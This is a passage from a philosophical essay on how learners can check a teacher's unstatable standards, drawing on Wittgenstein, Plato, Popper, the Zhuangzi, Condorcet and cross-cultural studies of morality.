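A tutor who says "I can't explain it, I just hear that this one is better" may seem to be like the diarist. M looks even more like him, since Murdoch deliberately removed D from the example. Murdoch resisted this way of thinking. Mac Cumhaill reports that Murdoch thought Wittgenstein's picture discredited the inner life, and that she called the *Investigations* as much a cage as his earlier work.

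The diarist needs something that could count against his impression that he is using "S" correctly. Words alone wouldn't give him that, because if he wrote himself a private definition, he would still have only his impression that he was following it. M has such a check. She thinks about D in words that other people use, such as "spontaneous" and "rude". If she now remembers D's mockery of a waiter as high spirits, her son could tell her that the waiter was in tears. She may also find an old letter in which D was kinder to her than she had noticed. The change happens entirely in M's mind, as Murdoch wanted, but the evidence for it comes from outside it.

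We can also test a judge who gives no reasons. Suppose the listening tutor hears every possible pair from ten unfamiliar fugues, in random order over several weeks, and says each time which is better. There are 45 pairs, so she could give 2^45 sets of answers, or about 35 trillion. Only 10!, or 3,628,800, of these sets rank the fugues in a single order, without her ever preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. If she chose at random, she would have about one chance in ten million of being this consistent. If she is, she is almost certainly responding to something in the fugues, whether or not she can say what.

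Her answers could be consistent and still track the wrong thing. She would be just as consistent if she always preferred the longer fugue. To rule this out, we could add long, clumsy fugues or compare her answers with those of good listeners who grew up elsewhere. These checks are imperfect, but the diarist has none.

Checks of this sort can fail a whole community as well as one person. If bandits don't count strangers' feelings as evidence about how to treat strangers, their agreement with one another no more confirms their view than a second copy of the morning paper confirms the first. A community is more likely to notice its mistakes if it lets something besides its own approval count against its judgments.

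### The bar in Paris

Wittgenstein also thought that a standard could itself be unmeasurable. In section 50 he said that we can say neither that the standard metre, a metal bar in Paris, is a metre long nor that it isn't. His point was only that the bar has a special role in measuring, because we use it to measure other things.

If an exemplar were like the standard metre bar, we could never ask whether the exemplar was any good. A tutor who treated Bach this way could use him to find fault with Telemann, but the question "Was Bach overrated?" would make no sense to her. Likewise, an admirer of Jean Vanier in 2019 could have ruled out in advance any inquiry into his conduct.

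The American philosopher Saul Kripke disagreed with Wittgenstein about the standard metre bar in *Naming and Necessity* (1980). He thought that the bar obviously had a length, and that people used the bar to pick out that length and call it "one metre". But the bar could have had a different length. If someone had heated it at that moment, it would have been longer than a metre. In Kripke's view, a sample can introduce a standard and then fail to meet it.

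Mac Cumhaill sets out the philosopher Cora Diamond's defence of Wittgenstein. If you ask a man how tall he is, and he puts his hand on top of his head and says "This tall!", he has told you nothing. Length makes sense only within practices of comparing one thing with another. On this view, Kripke wrongly imagines that the bar could have a length apart from all such practices.

The later history of the metre supports both Kripke and Diamond in part. In 1960 scientists replaced the bar with a definition based on the wavelength of a particular kind of light, because they wanted a more stable and exact standard. They had learned to measure length partly with the bar, and they later judged it inadequate. The standard was not the same thing as the sample, as Kripke held, but scientists could find fault with the bar only because they had many other ways of comparing lengths, as Diamond would expect.

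Exemplars can work in the same way. A pupil may learn from Bach what good counterpoint is and later notice a clumsy passage in Bach. To do so, he must have learned from other passages in Bach or from other music, because a passage compared only with itself will always match.

Wittgenstein's objection therefore doesn't rule out three of the four kinds of standard, provided people have some way of checking the verdicts they reach with them. An indefinable standard, like yellow, can meet this condition when we can compare what different people see in different lights. An uncodifiable standard meets it most easily, because people who teach by examples can disagree and argue about the examples. With an inexhaustible standard, we can judge one view of D more just than another, though we should be less confident that there is a final view towards which M is moving.

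An inexpressible standard cannot measure anything, because no observation could count for or against any claim about it. Something that words can't describe may still exist, and people may be right to revere it. But if a tutor tells her pupil that Bach is good in a way nobody can say anything about, she has told him nothing that either of them could be wrong about.

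## If the standard cannot be stated, what protects the learner from the teacher?

If only a tutor can hear whether a fugue is good, her pupil has to take her word for it, like a customer in a shop where the dial of the scales faces the grocer. The scales may be accurate and the grocer honest, but the customer can't check the weight. Similarly, even if the tutor's ear is reliable, she could misreport what she hears, or use her reputation for a good ear to get her own way about something else.

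Lewis and Puolimatka wanted a standard above the teacher because it would bind her. But a standard can make people's judgments right or wrong without protecting anybody. It protects a pupil only if someone besides the teacher can tell when she has departed from it and can do something about it. A standard that only she perceives will still restrain her if she is conscientious and would be ashamed to praise a fugue she found dull, but her pupil can't tell whether she is conscientious.

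### Plato's lesson for a tyrant

The *Seventh Letter* describes Plato's visits to Dionysius, the young tyrant of Syracuse. Scholars disagree about whether Plato wrote it, and some who accept the rest think someone else inserted the passage on knowledge. Dionysius had one lesson from Plato and then, Plato heard, wrote a handbook of philosophy. Plato answers that he has never written about the highest matters and never will, because nobody can explain them the way they explain other subjects. He says that after much conversation and a life lived together, a light is suddenly "kindled in one soul by a flame that leaps to it from another".

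Plato uses a circle to show why words are inadequate. We have the word "circle", a definition, drawings and the knowledge in our minds, but none of these is the circle itself. Any circle we draw is slightly imperfect, and people could have called round things "straight". He says the same of goodness, beauty and justice. But anyone can use a peg and a piece of string to check whether a wheel is round, and we have no comparable test for justice.

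Plato offers a check when he says that understanding comes from testing names, definitions and perceptions against each other "by question and answer without ill will". But he also describes two excuses that a bad teacher could use. If a critic refutes the teacher, the fault may lie in language and not in the teacher's mind. If a pupil sees nothing, he may lack a natural kinship with justice that no teaching can supply. Plato tested Dionysius by telling him how long and hard the studies would be, and he recommends this test partly because a pupil who gives up will blame himself and not his teacher.

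All of this may be fair, since violin teachers also warn beginners about years of scales, and some pupils do give up out of laziness. But a fraud could say the same things, and then no refutation or baffled pupil would ever count as evidence against him.

### Popper's question

The philosopher Karl Popper attacked Plato's politics in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). In the *Republic*, the few people who can see the Good govern everyone else, and they may lie for the city's benefit. For example, they rig the lottery that assigns sexual partners, so that the losers blame luck and not the rulers. Popper called this programme totalitarian. He thought Plato had gone wrong by asking who should rule, since the obvious answer is "the wise". Popper wanted to ask instead how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage.

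Ronald Levinson replied in *In Defense of Plato* (1953) that Popper had read Plato unfairly. Other defenders point out that Plato's rulers own no property and would rather study than govern, or argue that the city in the *Republic* mainly illustrates justice in a single soul. C. C. W. Taylor accepted that the city was totalitarian but called it paternalist, because its rulers aim at the citizens' own good.

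These replies make Plato's motives look better, but they don't explain how a citizen could find out that the rulers had stopped seeing the Good. Plato expected the rulers to make mistakes. In Book 8 of the *Republic*, the ideal city begins to decay when its rulers, though wise, miscalculate the right times for breeding children. He gives nobody outside the ruling class the power to correct them.

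Plato's other advice is closer to Popper's. In the *Laws* he says that no human being can hold unaccountable power without becoming arrogant and unjust. In the *Seventh Letter* he tells whichever side wins the civil war in Syracuse to invite about fifty older men from other Greek cities, have them swear to be impartial, and ask them to write laws for winners and losers alike. Everything will then depend, he says, on whether the winners obey the laws even better than the losers do. He calls this the second-best course, after his attempt to make Dionysius a philosopher. A tutor who is sure of her ear could likewise accept rules that would protect her pupil if she turned out to be wrong.

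### Zhuangzi's judge and his craftsmen

Such rules need somebody to apply them, and the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic named after a Chinese thinker of the fourth century BC, contains an argument that no neutral judge exists. Suppose you and I disagree and you win the debate. That doesn't make you right, so we look for a third person to decide. If he already agrees with one of us, the other has no reason to accept his ruling. If he disagrees with both of us, or agrees with both, he has only added another opinion.

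This is a good argument against a judge who only has opinions. But if we disagree about the length of a table, we can ask someone to measure it, and their earlier opinion won't matter because their answer will depend on the table. The argument is harder to answer when a Bach lover and a jazz lover disagree about which training is better, since anyone fit to judge has had one of the two trainings.

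The *Zhuangzi* also has stories of craftsmen who can't explain their skill. Cook Ding has cut up thousands of oxen with the same knife over nineteen years. It is still sharp because he slides it through the gaps at the joints, whereas an ordinary cook hacks at the bone and needs a new knife every month. Bian, a wheelwright, knows by feel how to work the chisel but can't put it into words or teach it to his son, so at seventy he is still making wheels.

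A customer who knows nothing about carpentry can see whether Bian's wheels turn, so a skill that can't be stated can still have results that outsiders can check. But those results don't prove that the skill is put to a worthwhile use. Ding's knife proves that he can cut up an ox without proving that anybody should eat beef, and a tutor's results can prove that she teaches listening well without proving that fugues are worth the time.

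### Pupils who answer back

Sometimes a pupil corrects his teacher and she gives way. If a teacher never does, that suggests she has no standard except her own approval. In the *Seventh Letter* Plato hoped that a student would eventually be able to find his way without a guide, and a teacher whose best pupils never manage this should worry.

The check fails when the teacher decides who is advanced enough to disagree with her. If she tells every doubter that he will understand in ten years, nobody can correct her until then, and the doubters may have left by then. Pupils can also surpass a teacher at something bad. The bandits' boy may grow up to humiliate strangers more inventively than his elders did and point out where their technique was clumsy.

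### Judges who have not met

Someone who doubts a tutor's ear can consult other judges. In the eighteenth century the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when this helps. If five judges are each right 70 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of them will be right about 84 per cent of the time. If all five learned from the same tutor and repeat her mistakes, the majority will be right the same 70 per cent of the time as a single judge. If some common prejudice makes each of them right only 30 per cent of the time, the majority will be right only about 16 per cent of the time, even if their mistakes are otherwise independent.

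People from one society often resemble the five judges with one tutor. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* notes that members of a society generally agree about how to behave in places such as offices and parks, while ratings of behaviour can differ significantly between societies. Children seem to learn this agreement. Duke University's *How Cultural Norms Shape Childhood Development* describes a study in which Dorsa Amir and colleagues played games about sharing, trust, forgiveness and honesty with more than 400 children aged five to thirteen in five societies. In all five, the youngest mostly looked after their own interests, but from about eight, children moved towards the norms of their own community. For example, Shuar children in Ecuador tried not to waste sweets, while children in some other societies became more willing to turn down an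 unfair advantage. Yet children and adults in all five societies agreed that people should forgive accidental mistakes. Agreement between communities that raise children so differently is better evidence than agreement within one.

### Sixty societies

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse looked for agreement of this kind on a much larger scale in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019). They think morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, and predicted that every society would approve of seven kinds of behaviour. They searched an archive of anthropologists' reports for passages about ethics in 60 societies. The archive's compilers had chosen these societies partly to reduce the chance that one had copied its morals from another. The researchers read 3,460 paragraphs and found 962 cases in which a passage presented one of the seven behaviours as good or bad. In 961 of those cases,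 the behaviour was presented as good. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired people bold enough to steal openly.

| Behaviour | Societies in which Curry and colleagues found approval |
|---|---|
| Respecting property | 90% |
| Helping family | 78% |
| Helping one's group | 73% |
| Returning favours and injuries | 72% |
| Respecting superiors | 58% |
| Being brave | 53% |
| Dividing disputed goods fairly | 15% |

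The low figures need not mean that the other societies disapproved, since the anthropologists may not have mentioned the subject. But the 961 cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because the coding rules counted the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. Two of the authors did the first coding. An outside coder who didn't know the hypothesis then checked the relevant passages, and agreed with their coding moderately well overall but poorly about fairness. The three then discussed their disagreements until they had resolved them all.

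Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the search to 256 societies by having a computer count words from lists for each of the seven values. They found most of the values in most societies, with small differences between regions. But word counts can't distinguish praise from blame, so "helping your family is good" and "helping your family is bad" get the same score. The method also overcounts. In the passages the computer read from the original 60 societies, human coders had found family values in 138, whereas the computer's model predicted them in 579 and was right about 110. The model also predicted fairness in 58 per cent of those societies, whereas the human coders had found it in 15 per cent.

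The larger study is only partly independent of the first, since Curry worked on both and both used the same archive. It also found apparent exceptions. Pashtun adults in one report encouraged children to steal, as a sign of self-reliance, and the !Kung San of southern Africa saw no value in fighting or aggressive masculinity. Alfano and colleagues think such cases show the seven values competing rather than a society rejecting one of them. That could be right, but a theory that explains every exception as a conflict between the values it proposes is hard to refute.

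Several critics published replies alongside the first study. The psychologist Paul Bloom objected that people everywhere also moralise about sex and the treatment of the dead, which may have little to do with cooperation. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban cited an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another. The hard worker thought it fairer to divide the money according to work, and the other player thought an equal split was fairer. Their shared belief in fairness didn't settle who should get what. The philosopher David Wong gave the example of Confucius, who said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, and the later Confucian Xunzi, who told sons to follow what is right when it conflicts with their father's wishes. Curry and colleagues had no measure of how societies rank such duties, though they had the impression that the rankings differ.

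Newer research finds a similar mixture. Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues, in *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*, estimate that people punish wrongs done to others in about 94 per cent of 60 mostly nonindustrial societies. But punishing on behalf of relatives is more common where kinship organises more of social life. A rival theory divides morality into five domains, including care and purity. *Unearthing the Foundations* tested it in three small-scale populations and did not consistently find the five domains. The Hadza and Datoga of Tanzania reacted more strongly than Americans to violations of purity and less strongly to failures of care. *Global directions of change in moral norms* found a worldwide pattern in how moral opinions are changing, using long-running international surveys that cover richer countries better than poorer ones.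 In *Morality*, an encyclopedia article on the science of moral judgment, Barrett (2026) still considers it an open question whether any moral universals exist.

### What the agreement supports

The evidence makes it hard to believe that moral standards are merely local inventions. If they were, we would expect more societies to despise people for helping their families or returning favours. A teacher who tells Johnny to return what he borrowed can reasonably say that neither she nor her town made up the rule.

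But Curry and colleagues explain the agreement without appealing to any value that holds regardless of what people feel. On their theory, people approve of cooperation because evolution and culture have equipped them to live together. A moral realist can also explain the agreement, by saying that people everywhere have recognised the same truth. Both explanations predict agreement, so finding it gives us little reason to prefer either. Nearly everyone likes sugar, for example, but we don't conclude that sweetness would be good even if no creature enjoyed it.

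The shared values also permit terrible lessons. In the coding rules, respect for property meant not stealing "from your group at least", and helping one's group included going to war for it. The bandits who raised the boy could honour most of the seven values among themselves. Curry and colleagues say that people condemn thieves who loyally cooperate to rob a bank, because the robbery damages some larger cooperation. That gives a reason to condemn the robbers, but somebody still has to decide whose cooperation counts. None of the seven values gives a fourteen-year-old a reason to prefer Bach to Telemann.

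### Open lessons and open doors

A parent who doubts a tutor can also sit in on a lesson. The tutor may not be able to say what makes a fugue good, but she can let people see what she plays, how she treats a pupil who disagrees, and who pays her. Puolimatka argues that people can criticise an influence they can see but often miss a hidden one. Openness therefore helps observers detect secret payments, threats and lies, but not sincere mistakes. They also have to know what to look for. A visitor may mistake a pupil's anxious attention for love of music, and the tutor may be kinder when she is being watched.

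A pupil who dislikes what he finds needs to be able to leave. Foucault thought power became domination when one side had little freedom to act, and Plato's stay in Syracuse is a good example. Dionysius lodged him in the palace garden, where the gatekeeper would not let him out without orders, and no merchant would have taken him aboard against the tyrant's wishes. He got home only because friends in Taras sent a ship and an envoy to ask for his release.

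Pupils' departures are weaker evidence about a tutor than we might hope. A pupil may leave a good tutor because scales are boring, or stay with a bad one because he can't bear to disappoint her. Those who stay can also give a misleading impression. If ninety of a tutor's hundred pupils leave in the first year and the other ten adore her, a visitor in the second year will meet only admirers, so he should ask to speak to the ninety who left.

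### More than one authority

Puolimatka believes that objective values exist and that we can know them, but he also thinks that all our ideas about them may be mistaken. He concludes that families, schools, other institutions and the state should share authority over a child's education. The argument is attractive because it doesn't require us to settle whether values are objective. A realist may be wrong about the Good and an anti-realist about what a child will come to care about, so both have a reason to let someone else object.

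Dividing authority over a learner lets one party catch mistakes that another makes. It also limits the harm from mistakes that nobody catches, since a child who spends an hour a week with a bad tutor has other adults to learn from. It fails when the authorities share a prejudice. The fifty lawgivers whom Plato recommended for Syracuse had to be mature men with property, families and respectable ancestors, so they might all have overlooked the same injustice to the poor. It can also fail because each authority assumes that another is paying attention. A school and a child's parents may each assume that the other has checked the tutor.

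### Checking the three tutors

| Check | Listening tutor | Affection tutor | Paid tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the pupil correct her? | Yes, by pointing to the score | Only at the cost of her warmth | Yes, about the music |
| Do independent judges agree with her? | Many will about Bach, but fewer about making a teenager study him | Many will about Bach, which tells us nothing about her coldness | Many will about Bach, which tells us nothing about the label |
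| Can others see how she works? | Yes, and the lessons go on as before | Yes, unless she behaves better in company | They can see the lessons but not the payments |
| Can the pupil leave? | Yes, though he may leave only because he is bored | Yes, but he may dread her disappointment | Yes, but he doesn't know he has a reason to |
| Does anyone share her authority? | A second teacher can introduce him to Telemann | A parent can notice that he is anxious before lessons | A music school can make her declare her income |

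The affection tutor is the easiest to catch, if somebody asks the pupil how he feels about disagreeing with her. The paid tutor can pass every check that concerns only music, so someone has to look at her accounts to catch her. That person does not need to understand fugues or have a theory of beauty.

The listening tutor does best on these checks, but they can't confirm everything she says. When she has pointed out all she can and still insists that one fugue is better, her pupil can compare her judgment with that of other judges or wait to see whether he comes to agree. He can't yet check her judgment directly, and may never be able to.

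Independent judges might also have stopped her if she had lived in the late eighteenth century, when many listeners thought Bach's music old-fashioned. Most judges could have disagreed with her for ranking him above the composers of the day. If she had needed their agreement before playing him to a pupil, the pupil would then have missed something worth hearing. It would have been better to let her play whatever she believed in, and to make sure that the pupil could say he was bored, hear other music and go home.
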